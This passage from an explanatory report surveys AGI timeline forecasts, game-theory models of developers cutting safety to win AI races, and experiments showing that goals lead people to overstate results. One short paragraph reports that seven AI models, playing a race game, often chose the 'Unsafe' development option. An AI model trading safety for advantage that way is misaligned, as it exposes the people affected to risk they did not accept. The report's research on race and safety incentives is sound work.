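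AI has met or nearly met some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts earlier than expected. In another round, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores may be lower. In the spring 2026 round, experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey was over. Experts who underestimate progress in programming could still be right about AGI, which covers far more work. But a planner should treat 2050 as the panel's view in May 2026, six months before METR's assessment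 of Anthropic.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. At the start of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that by April they had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their medians for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

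Kokotajlo and Lifland had both decided that the length of coding task AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought, every 4 months for Kokotajlo (down from 5.5) and every 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of the shift in his forecast came from changing the task length he thought the same milestone required.

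Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and their forecast dates became only slightly earlier. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

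The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which they took to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of a multiple that high by November. The update's methods produce dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The early date comes from using only the model runs that match the METR estimate, and the late one from extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up.

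Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the miss. But the model behind the new dates had recently been badly wrong, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about why.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but argues that this is evidence only about the first of two milestones, automating AI research, and not about the second, an AI that beats experts at nearly everything. METR measured progress towards the first. Getting from there to the second may require data from other fields, which faster AI research does not supply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher would quickly build the more general system, although he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If he is right about the second step, the choice of milestone matters little to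 planners. If Tadepalli is right, the two could be years apart, and a headline about "superintelligence in 2027" would be wrong even if AI research were fully automated that year.

Tadepalli also doubts the employees' reports. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. He suspects that fewer would have said the equivalent, "1,100% more productive". He also calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI, which he converts into only about a 1.3-fold speed-up. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Still, estimates of speed and answers about trade-offs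 should be roughly consistent, and so far they are not.

Even one forecaster's record can mix different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median year for AGI as about 2070 in his 2018 forecast and 2030 in his November 2020 forecast. The first figure is a rough extrapolation from a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The second comes from a remark about the "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. He clearly came to expect AI sooner, but the 40-year difference is between forecasts of two different milestones.

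### Why more evidence may not settle the dates

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss AI R&D automation. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while people are still better at some important things. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research works:

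- *Explosion*: AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and remaining obstacles soon fall.
- *Fizzle*: AI does a growing share of the research, but each advance takes so much more effort than the last that progress levels off anyway.
- *Amdahl's law*: some work resists automation and sets the overall pace. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast.
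- *Expanding pie*: whenever AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of human work.

These pictures make it easy to explain away results that don't fit them. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI automates more research tasks, the first person can reply that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so researchers will reach the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be able to settle the dispute in advance.

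The workshop cannot show how common each view is, because the participants were invited and the report gives no count. But its diagnosis fits the argument about METR's findings well. Participants disagreed about whether an AI that excels at AI research would transfer that skill to fields where progress depends on slow physical experiments. Tadepalli raised much the same issue 16 months later, and more measurements inside Anthropic would not settle it.

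Companies could help with narrower milestones. Toner and colleagues propose tracking AI's progress through increasingly advanced research skills, from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills, so clear evidence that a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming might appear only shortly before it arrives. Companies could also record whether their researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do, as the expanding-pie view predicts.

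### A three-year project under two wordings

Suppose a safety team starts a three-year project in January 2026 and takes its dates from the AI Impacts survey. The team wants its safeguards ready before the chance of "human-level AI" reaches 10%, because waiting until the chance is 50% would be reckless if the safeguards matter.

The forecast date for a 10% chance of "human-level" AI is 2027 if the term means every task and 2037 if it means every occupation. The project finishes in January 2029, about two years after the first date and eight years before the second. Both dates appear in the abstract of the same paper, and the team could have picked either without noticing that it had made a choice.

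More recent forecasts give a similar result. A three-year project that starts in January 2027 will finish around January 2030. That is over two years after the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, but nine years before 2039, the year by which the median expert on the 2026 panel sees a 25% chance of AGI. That chance is conditional on the panel eventually agreeing that AGI exists. The wording explains only part of the gap, because the forecasters also differ.

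The team should choose a milestone based on what the safeguard is for. If it is building tools to check research done by AI, it needs them when AI starts doing most of the research, whether or not robots can perform surgery by then. Even with the right milestone, the forecast date may be off by years in either direction. Mowshowitz rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. A team could meet both objections by delivering a rough version in the first year and improving it afterwards.

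### What researchers want and what they do

Surveys can also ask whether AGI is a good goal. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). According to van der Weij's summary, 77% prioritised designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI, and 23% favoured direct pursuit.

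This is weak evidence of opposition to AGI, because the options are not mutually exclusive. A researcher who strongly wants AGI could still choose the first option because they believe AGI should come only with acceptable risks. OpenAI's or Anthropic's leaders could probably choose it too. The sample is also mostly academic, so it provides little evidence about the views of those who set targets at frontier developers.

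In a second result, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported. But Ticong (2025) changed the wording in the headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, reporting that 76% considered AGI an "unrealistic goal". Someone who expects AGI to need a new method could easily agree with the first statement and reject the second.

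None of these surveys shows how a target affects the people who adopt it, and some of the questions deliberately exclude the subject. When Grace and colleagues asked about individual tasks, they defined "feasible" as something a leading lab could build within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether it would. The AI Futures Project likewise assumes that nobody deliberately slows down much, so readers cannot tell from its dates whether publishing them makes a slowdown more likely.

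Researchers' opinions about priorities are a poor substitute for evidence of what they do. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does, but respondents generally did not think the alignment problem was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. To find out whether researchers move into safety research after a milestone date changes, someone would have to track their hiring, budgets and schedules.

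## What formal models say about racing towards a known goal

The claim that a race to AGI makes developers cut corners on safety comes largely from mathematical models. A modeller specifies who is competing, what each side can choose and what each outcome is worth, then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no competitor can gain by changing only their own. Even when the mathematics is correct, the conclusions can be wrong if the assumptions don't fit AI companies, and some of the best-known conclusions reverse when one assumption changes.

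### Cutting safety to finish first

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

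A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution, so the effect of skimping on safety depends on the maximum capability *μ*. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that point rarely changes the winner, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, it nearly always could.

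Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge. In each case *s* cannot exceed 1.

| What teams know | Safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | *s* = *μ* / (*en*) |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | *s* = *Δ* / *e* for the strongest team, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up |

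When teams know nothing, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).

When teams know everything, the leader must keep the runner-up from overtaking. The runner-up could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal at *s* = *Δ*/*e*, and if the leader's safety were any higher, the runner-up would overtake.

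### Two teams with numbers

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (*e* = 1), capabilities range from 0 to 2, and Team A has a capability of 1.5.

If Team A knows only its own capability of 1.5, it chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and accepts a 25% risk of disaster if it wins. When both teams know each other's capabilities, Team A's choice depends on its lead. If the rival's capability is 1.3, Team A leads by only 0.2 and cuts its safety level to 0.2, raising the risk to 80%. If the rival's capability is 0.5, Team A leads by a full point and can choose complete safety.

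Knowing the rival's position therefore reduces Team A's safety effort whenever its lead is under 0.75. If Team A is ahead, its lead is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5, so it is under 0.75 half the time. But learning that the lead is small can cut safety from 0.75 almost to zero, whereas learning that it is large raises safety only to 1 at most. On average, Team A's safety is 0.67 when it knows its rival's position, compared with 0.75 when it doesn't.

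Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster. The percentages below follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Three teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 42% |

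In the last column, where the teams are less hostile and skimping matters more, it becomes safer for them to see each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability now chooses a safety level of at most 0.67, because even the strongest team fears a rival it can't see. A team that can see its rival's capability needs a lead of only 0.5 to be completely safe. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, open information is safer than private information when *μ* is below about 1.67, but with an enmity of 1 it is never safer.

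The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* summarises this as "information also increases the risks". That is too strong, as the paper's discussion of low enmity shows. Information always increases the risks only when compared with complete ignorance, and that comparison has little practical relevance now. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that teams were ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be, but a developer that tests its models every week knows something about its capability.

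The finding that adding teams increases the danger is more robust. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Later models with quite different structures support the general finding. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

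### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of that set-up but add luck. Two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, cutting corners barely raises a state's chance of winning, so both states choose to be safe.

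Allowing for luck changes the conclusion about openness. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, and riskier above that. If a slight edge guarantees victory, two states that discover they are level have a strong reason to cut safety, but that reason weakens quickly as luck plays a larger part. A state that can't see its rival's progress can't react to a near-tie, so luck changes its behaviour much less. As *m* grows without limit, the results converge on those of Armstrong and colleagues, whose warning about openness therefore applies to an extreme case.

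Which case is closer to AI development depends on the milestone. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. Training a larger version of a current model is an iteration. Getting an AI to learn on the job looked more like a search, because nobody had managed it well when GPT-5 scored zero on it. It might therefore be safe for a developer to reveal how far it is from solving that problem, but not how far it is from finishing its next training run.

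The models also differ on who bears the harm from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety steps move faster but risk only their own winnings, so they have more reason to be careful than if the harm fell partly on others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a disaster harms every player equally, so its size doesn't affect a developer's decision to wait or deploy. This holds only if the developer expects the same risk whether or not it waits. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk does change, because a more careful winner makes disaster less likely. The assumption of equal risk might fit a developer who is convinced that a reckless rival will deploy next month regardless.

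### Passing a milestone first, and being caught

None of these models has a milestone on the way to the goal. Economists studying patent races included one in their models in the 1980s. In Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), two firms must each complete two equally difficult stages, and the first to finish both wins the whole prize. Each firm chooses its *speed*, meaning its chance of a breakthrough per unit of time, and each increase in speed costs more than the last. A firm raises its speed until the added cost per unit of speed equals what it would gain from a breakthrough.

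Grossman and Shapiro prove that the firm that has passed the first stage always works harder than the one that hasn't. If the follower catches up, both firms work harder than before. Solving their equations for a simple case gives a sense of how large these differences are. In this case, the prize is 1, the discount rate is 0.1, there are no fixed costs, and running costs are half the square of a firm's speed.

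| Stage of the race | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has passed the first stage | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| One firm has passed it | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both have passed it | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.39 |

When one firm passes the milestone, the combined speed hardly changes, because the leader speeds up and the discouraged follower slows down. When the follower catches up, the combined speed almost doubles. The value of the leader's position falls from 0.53 to 0.30, so the amount it would gain by winning rises from 0.47 to 0.70.

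In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader typically speeds up after the first breakthrough, but not always. They construct cases in which the leader slows down because it faces less competition, and one in which the follower speeds up. If fixed costs are high or the prize is small, the follower may drop out. Harris and Vickers also found, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows, although a later laboratory test gave their model only limited support.

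Extra effort in a race is not necessarily dangerous. The firms competing for patents wasted money on it but hurt nobody. But if AI developers get some of their extra speed by shortening safety tests, the patent models and Armstrong and colleagues' near-ties both suggest that the riskiest moment is when a second company reaches a milestone. With frontier companies a few months apart, that moment would come soon after the first company reached it.

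Grossman and Shapiro also consider granting the patent to whichever firm completes the first stage, so that the loser has to stop. This removes competition in the second stage, but in some of their simulations the firms compete harder in the first. A prize for an intermediate milestone can therefore make the most intense part of the race happen earlier.

### When competitors can respond to each other

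Grossman and Shapiro admit that their model is unrealistic in assuming that firms see immediately when a rival passes the first stage. AI companies often keep their best models private for months. Would it be safer if they kept their progress secret for longer?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests that it would usually be more dangerous. In its model, two firms keep developing until they choose to stop for good, and every further step risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far they go. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, neither dares to stop first, and in one possible equilibrium both race until disaster strikes.

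More transparency doesn't always help. If the firms only moderately trust each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Detection has to become even faster before stopping first is attractive again.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume rather than having to stop for good. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of that research. Suppose *g* is one half and racing side by side would make each firm's profits grow by 20% a year. Keeping pace with safety research would halve that growth to 10%. If the risk is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms get, both are better off keeping pace only when racing carries a disaster rate above about 10% a year.

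Even then, firms may not pace. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, and in a middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Self-interest rules out racing only when the risk is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

This result concerns a different kind of information from Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness, though the two seem to conflict. Armstrong's teams make a single choice, and learning that a rival is close can only change how much safety they give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so a firm that can see its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too. Information about where a rival stands can therefore harm the same companies that would benefit from knowing whether it is keeping its word.

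*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the stretch between two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, from an Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In the model, three labs cross it in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common limit on research. They would slow to the same pace if every lab immediately published its capability findings, because no lab could get ahead by speeding up and each would bear all the danger that its own research added.

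Grossman and Shapiro reach nearly the opposite result. In their model, when the leader licenses its first-stage result to the follower, both firms enter the most intense phase of the race. The results differ because either firm can still win the second stage alone, while Gan's ideal case leaves no prize for a single winner. A company that publishes how it reached one milestone but keeps its later work secret is in the same position as Grossman and Shapiro's firms, so partial openness may speed up a race that complete openness would slow.

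Gan takes the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs put half of their computing into research. The model therefore gives an estimate of how strong the competition must be if labs behave that way, but its dates shouldn't count as evidence that labs will race.

### Deadlines inside a company

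A milestone target also affects the people who have to meet it. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a funder who pays a researcher to complete a two-stage project. The researcher can secretly spend the money on other things, and only the researcher knows whether the first stage is finished, because the funder sees only the final result.

A single fixed deadline works badly here, because a researcher who hasn't finished the first stage as the deadline approaches knows there is no longer time for both stages and stops trying. The funder could threaten to cancel the project unless the researcher reports progress by an earlier date, but a researcher who had made no progress would then falsely report some. Such lies seem to be common. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false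 reporting, most often in estimates and status reports.

The best contract in this model has a *soft deadline*. Funding is certain until that date, when the funder asks whether the first stage is complete. A researcher who says yes gets a short, firm deadline to finish the project. One who says no goes on probation, during which the funder may cancel the project at any moment, with a constant probability, until the researcher reports progress. The researcher has no incentive to claim success falsely, because the short deadline leaves too little time to complete both stages. There is also no incentive to hide success, because the funder might cancel a project that is nearly finished.

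Green and Taylor also find that the funder benefits from making reports slightly costly to submit and from making the first stage somewhat harder than the second. The funder does worse if researchers are kept from seeing their own progress.

For an AI company, this supports dividing a distant target into stages and allowing some slippage at the first one, but it gives much weaker support for a hard final deadline. The researcher in Green and Taylor's model can waste money but can't finish faster by skipping a safety test, and the final result is easy to verify. An AI researcher with two months left might be very tempted to skip tests, and the company might not discover the problem until the model was in use. The short deadline that keeps reports honest could therefore be the most dangerous part of the contract, unless someone outside the team facing the deadline decides when testing is complete.

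### When a roadmap invites a crash programme

The models so far assume that the competitors are already racing. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) consider what might lead a government to join. Their argument is verbal rather than mathematical, and it depends on how easily people can divide a problem up, which they call its *surface area*. If progress requires one deep idea after another, extra money achieves little. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as isotope separation and metallurgy, and engineers could work on all of them at once.

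Once a problem reaches that condition it is "sprintable": a huge injection of money could finish it within several years. Levin and Maas call this period the *runway*. Their standard for a sprint is the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, each of which took about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, or roughly $80 billion a year at the scale of 2020. They suggest six signs that AGI is approaching the runway:

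- Researchers have divided the problem into well-defined parts.
- They can predict how much progress a given amount of data, computing or time will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent.
- There are several ways around each likely obstacle.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Companies and governments behave as if they know something, for example by suddenly seeking far more money.

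The danger is that governments' incentives could change abruptly. As long as no amount of money would buy AGI, a government loses little by cooperating with others. Once a sprint looks possible, a government may start one immediately, even if it isn't sure, because it reasons that its rivals can see the same opportunity. A good public roadmap could unintentionally trigger this, because the features that make it useful to researchers are also signs that a sprint is possible.

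Levin and Maas consider whether measuring the distance to the runway would itself be harmful. They think the benefits probably outweigh the risk, because open discussion is better than governments guessing in private. This is plausible if a government would otherwise overestimate its rivals and panic, but less convincing if it hadn't been thinking about AGI at all, which is roughly the situation Levin and Maas described in 2020.

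Some of their evidence is now out of date. They judged that AGI was probably not yet sprintable, partly because no AI lab had even a few billion dollars of funding a year, and they thought private companies could not afford a sprint. OpenAI now plans to spend $1.4 trillion on computing, enough to pay for a sprint of the size they described for about 17 years. When a company with a budget like that announces a dated milestone, governments see the last sign on the list, whatever the company says about safety. The private sector may also have begun the sprint without a government.

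The argument is weakest where it moves from "we can sprint" to "we must". Levin and Maas treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did for AI companies, but they don't calculate the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that a state that feared disaster enough would prefer to hold back if it could see its rival holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a two-country model in which self-interest can also favour a moratorium. A roadmap that described the dangers of each stage as clearly as the route might therefore deter a sprint, but only if governments believed it and could monitor each other.

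### Announcing targets and revealing progress

No model here compares a race with an announced target to the same race without one. In all of them, the finishing line is there from the start and everyone agrees where it is. They apply to announcements only through the quantities an announcement might change. In most of the models, danger rises if a target draws in new competitors, makes rivals value winning more, or comes with a plan so clear that luck matters less. A target that repeats what everyone already believed should have little effect in any of them.

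A company with a large, visible lead can probably reveal its position without making its rivals more reckless, and might discourage them. If two companies are nearly level, it matters whom they tell. In the models, rivals either have information or lack it, but a company could show its internal results only to an independent inspector. The inspector could then confirm that the company had kept to an agreed limit without revealing how close the race was. None of the models covers whether inspectors could keep that secret when AI researchers move between companies so often.

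The models are most incomplete in how they treat safety. In those of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, safety work only slows a developer down. In practice, some of it makes products better, since customers also want an AI that follows instructions. The models therefore leave out anything like Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which competition increases safety effort. They also lack any milestone for safety itself, such as a working test for deception, so they cannot show what would happen if companies competed to reach one.

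## What laboratory experiments show about goals and thresholds

Most of the laboratory evidence on milestone targets comes from experiments unrelated to AI. The participants were mainly students, who made words from jumbled letters or bought poker chips and earned small sums of money. But unlike the formal models, these experiments show how real people behave.

### An AI race between two players

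One experiment closely resembles the race models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and asked each to represent a company racing a rival to "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. 340 people finished the experiment.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback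 and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 9 + 50 = 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they each earn 18 + 50 = 68 points but keep them only 10% of the time, for an average of 6.8. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins outright with 110.4 points and a 10% risk of losing them, for an average of 99.4. Choosing Unsafe once therefore raises a player's average score substantially if the rival doesn't respond, but both players score very poorly if they keep choosing it.

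From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for gambling would predict their choices. Neither prediction held, and both risk groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals' choices. A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 70% chance after seeing the rival choose it in the previous round. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's models of firms that respond to each other.

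The paper's title stresses a different pattern, that players who fell behind took more risks, but the evidence for this is weak. It appears after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with leaders taking more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

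The game has no milestones, players never know when the race will end, and setbacks harm only the winner. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a target makes rivals start taking risks, but it does support the idea that they copy each other's risky behaviour.

Two other sources of evidence are even less suited to that question. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play reacted differently to risk and to their rivals, and a model could recall the rules well but be poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. The models are poor substitutes for human participants. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI races, uses people, but *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) bases its lessons on the impressions of three senior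 facilitators, with no comparison group.

### Goals and honest reporting

In Green and Taylor's model, researchers falsely report progress when they would gain from doing so. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested whether a goal can make people misreport even when doing so earns them no money.

In one experiment, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters, and repeated this for seven rounds with different letters. One group was told to do its best. A second group was given a goal of nine words a round, the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot study. Participants in the third group had the same goal and earned $2 for every round in which they met it.

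Afterwards, participants checked their own words with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, and the experimenters left the room, so lying seemed impossible to detect. But a final round had used a different set of letters for each person, which let the researchers match answer sheets to workbooks without knowing whose they were.

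| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal plus $2 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Rounds with nine or more words | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| People who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Rounds with eight words reported as nine | 15% | 34% | 48% |

People with goals overstated their results more often than people without them, especially when they were one word short of the goal. In the goal groups, people falsely claimed success significantly more often than they falsely reported failure, relative to the opportunities for each. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because careless people would also have reported misses when they had succeeded.

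The evidence is stronger for the paid goal than for the unpaid one. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests comparing each goal group's overstating with that of the do-your-best group give p-values of about 0.01 for the paid group and about 0.10 for the unpaid group. The two goal groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't establish how much the money added.

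A manager who saw only the answer sheets would have been misled more often by the groups with goals. According to the paper's counts, about 17% of claimed successes were false in the do-your-best group, compared with 26% for the unpaid goal and 29% for the paid one. Yet the paid group also made nine words about twice as often as the do-your-best group, so most of the extra successes it reported were real. (The differences in average word counts were not statistically significant. Schweitzer and colleagues think the one-minute limit left little room for extra effort to pay off.)

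This mixture of benefits and harms led to a public argument. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accepted that hundreds of studies show specific, challenging goals improving performance, but argued that researchers had overstated the benefits and neglected the harms. One of their examples was the Ford Pinto. According to CBS News, Ford's managers required a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and the designers met both goals partly by putting the fuel tank where a rear-end collision could make it explode.

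Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had spent decades documenting the benefits of goals, accused the critics of poor scholarship and of relying on anecdotes. They had a point about the anecdotes. Most large companies have ambitious goals, so a writer looking for disasters among them will find some, and one case like the Pinto isn't evidence of how often such goals do harm. But the charge doesn't apply to the anagram experiment, which had a comparison group. In their reply, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics compared goals to a strong medicine that people should prescribe carefully and monitor closely. By then the two sides disagreed more about how common the harms were than about whether they existed.

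Later research has looked at why goals lead to dishonesty. *Motivated to disengage* calls the literature on the dark side of goals "nascent" and argues that potential rewards are an incomplete explanation. It looks instead at people's commitment to a goal and how they excuse their own behaviour. In the anagram experiment, however, people who overstated their performance were no more committed to the goal than those who didn't. Another study, described in Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, found that one difficult goal after another can exhaust people and make them behave less ethically. That would be worrying for a company with a series of closely spaced milestones.

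Dishonesty could be more or less likely at an AI lab with a launch date than among students solving anagrams. A false report about a safety test could be worth far more than $2, but colleagues can check the work, and people who lie may lose their jobs. Schweitzer and colleagues expect goals to cause less dishonesty when others can see what a person has done. They studied only people whose goals were set by someone else, which describes most of a company's staff but not the executives who chose the launch date.

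The finding about near misses is the most likely to carry over to safety testing. Many safety tests are scored against a pass mark, and a team whose model falls just short may have to choose between delaying the launch and finding a reason to count the result as a pass. If the team also grades its own test, it has much the same opportunity to overstate the result as a student with eight words.

### Known and unknown thresholds

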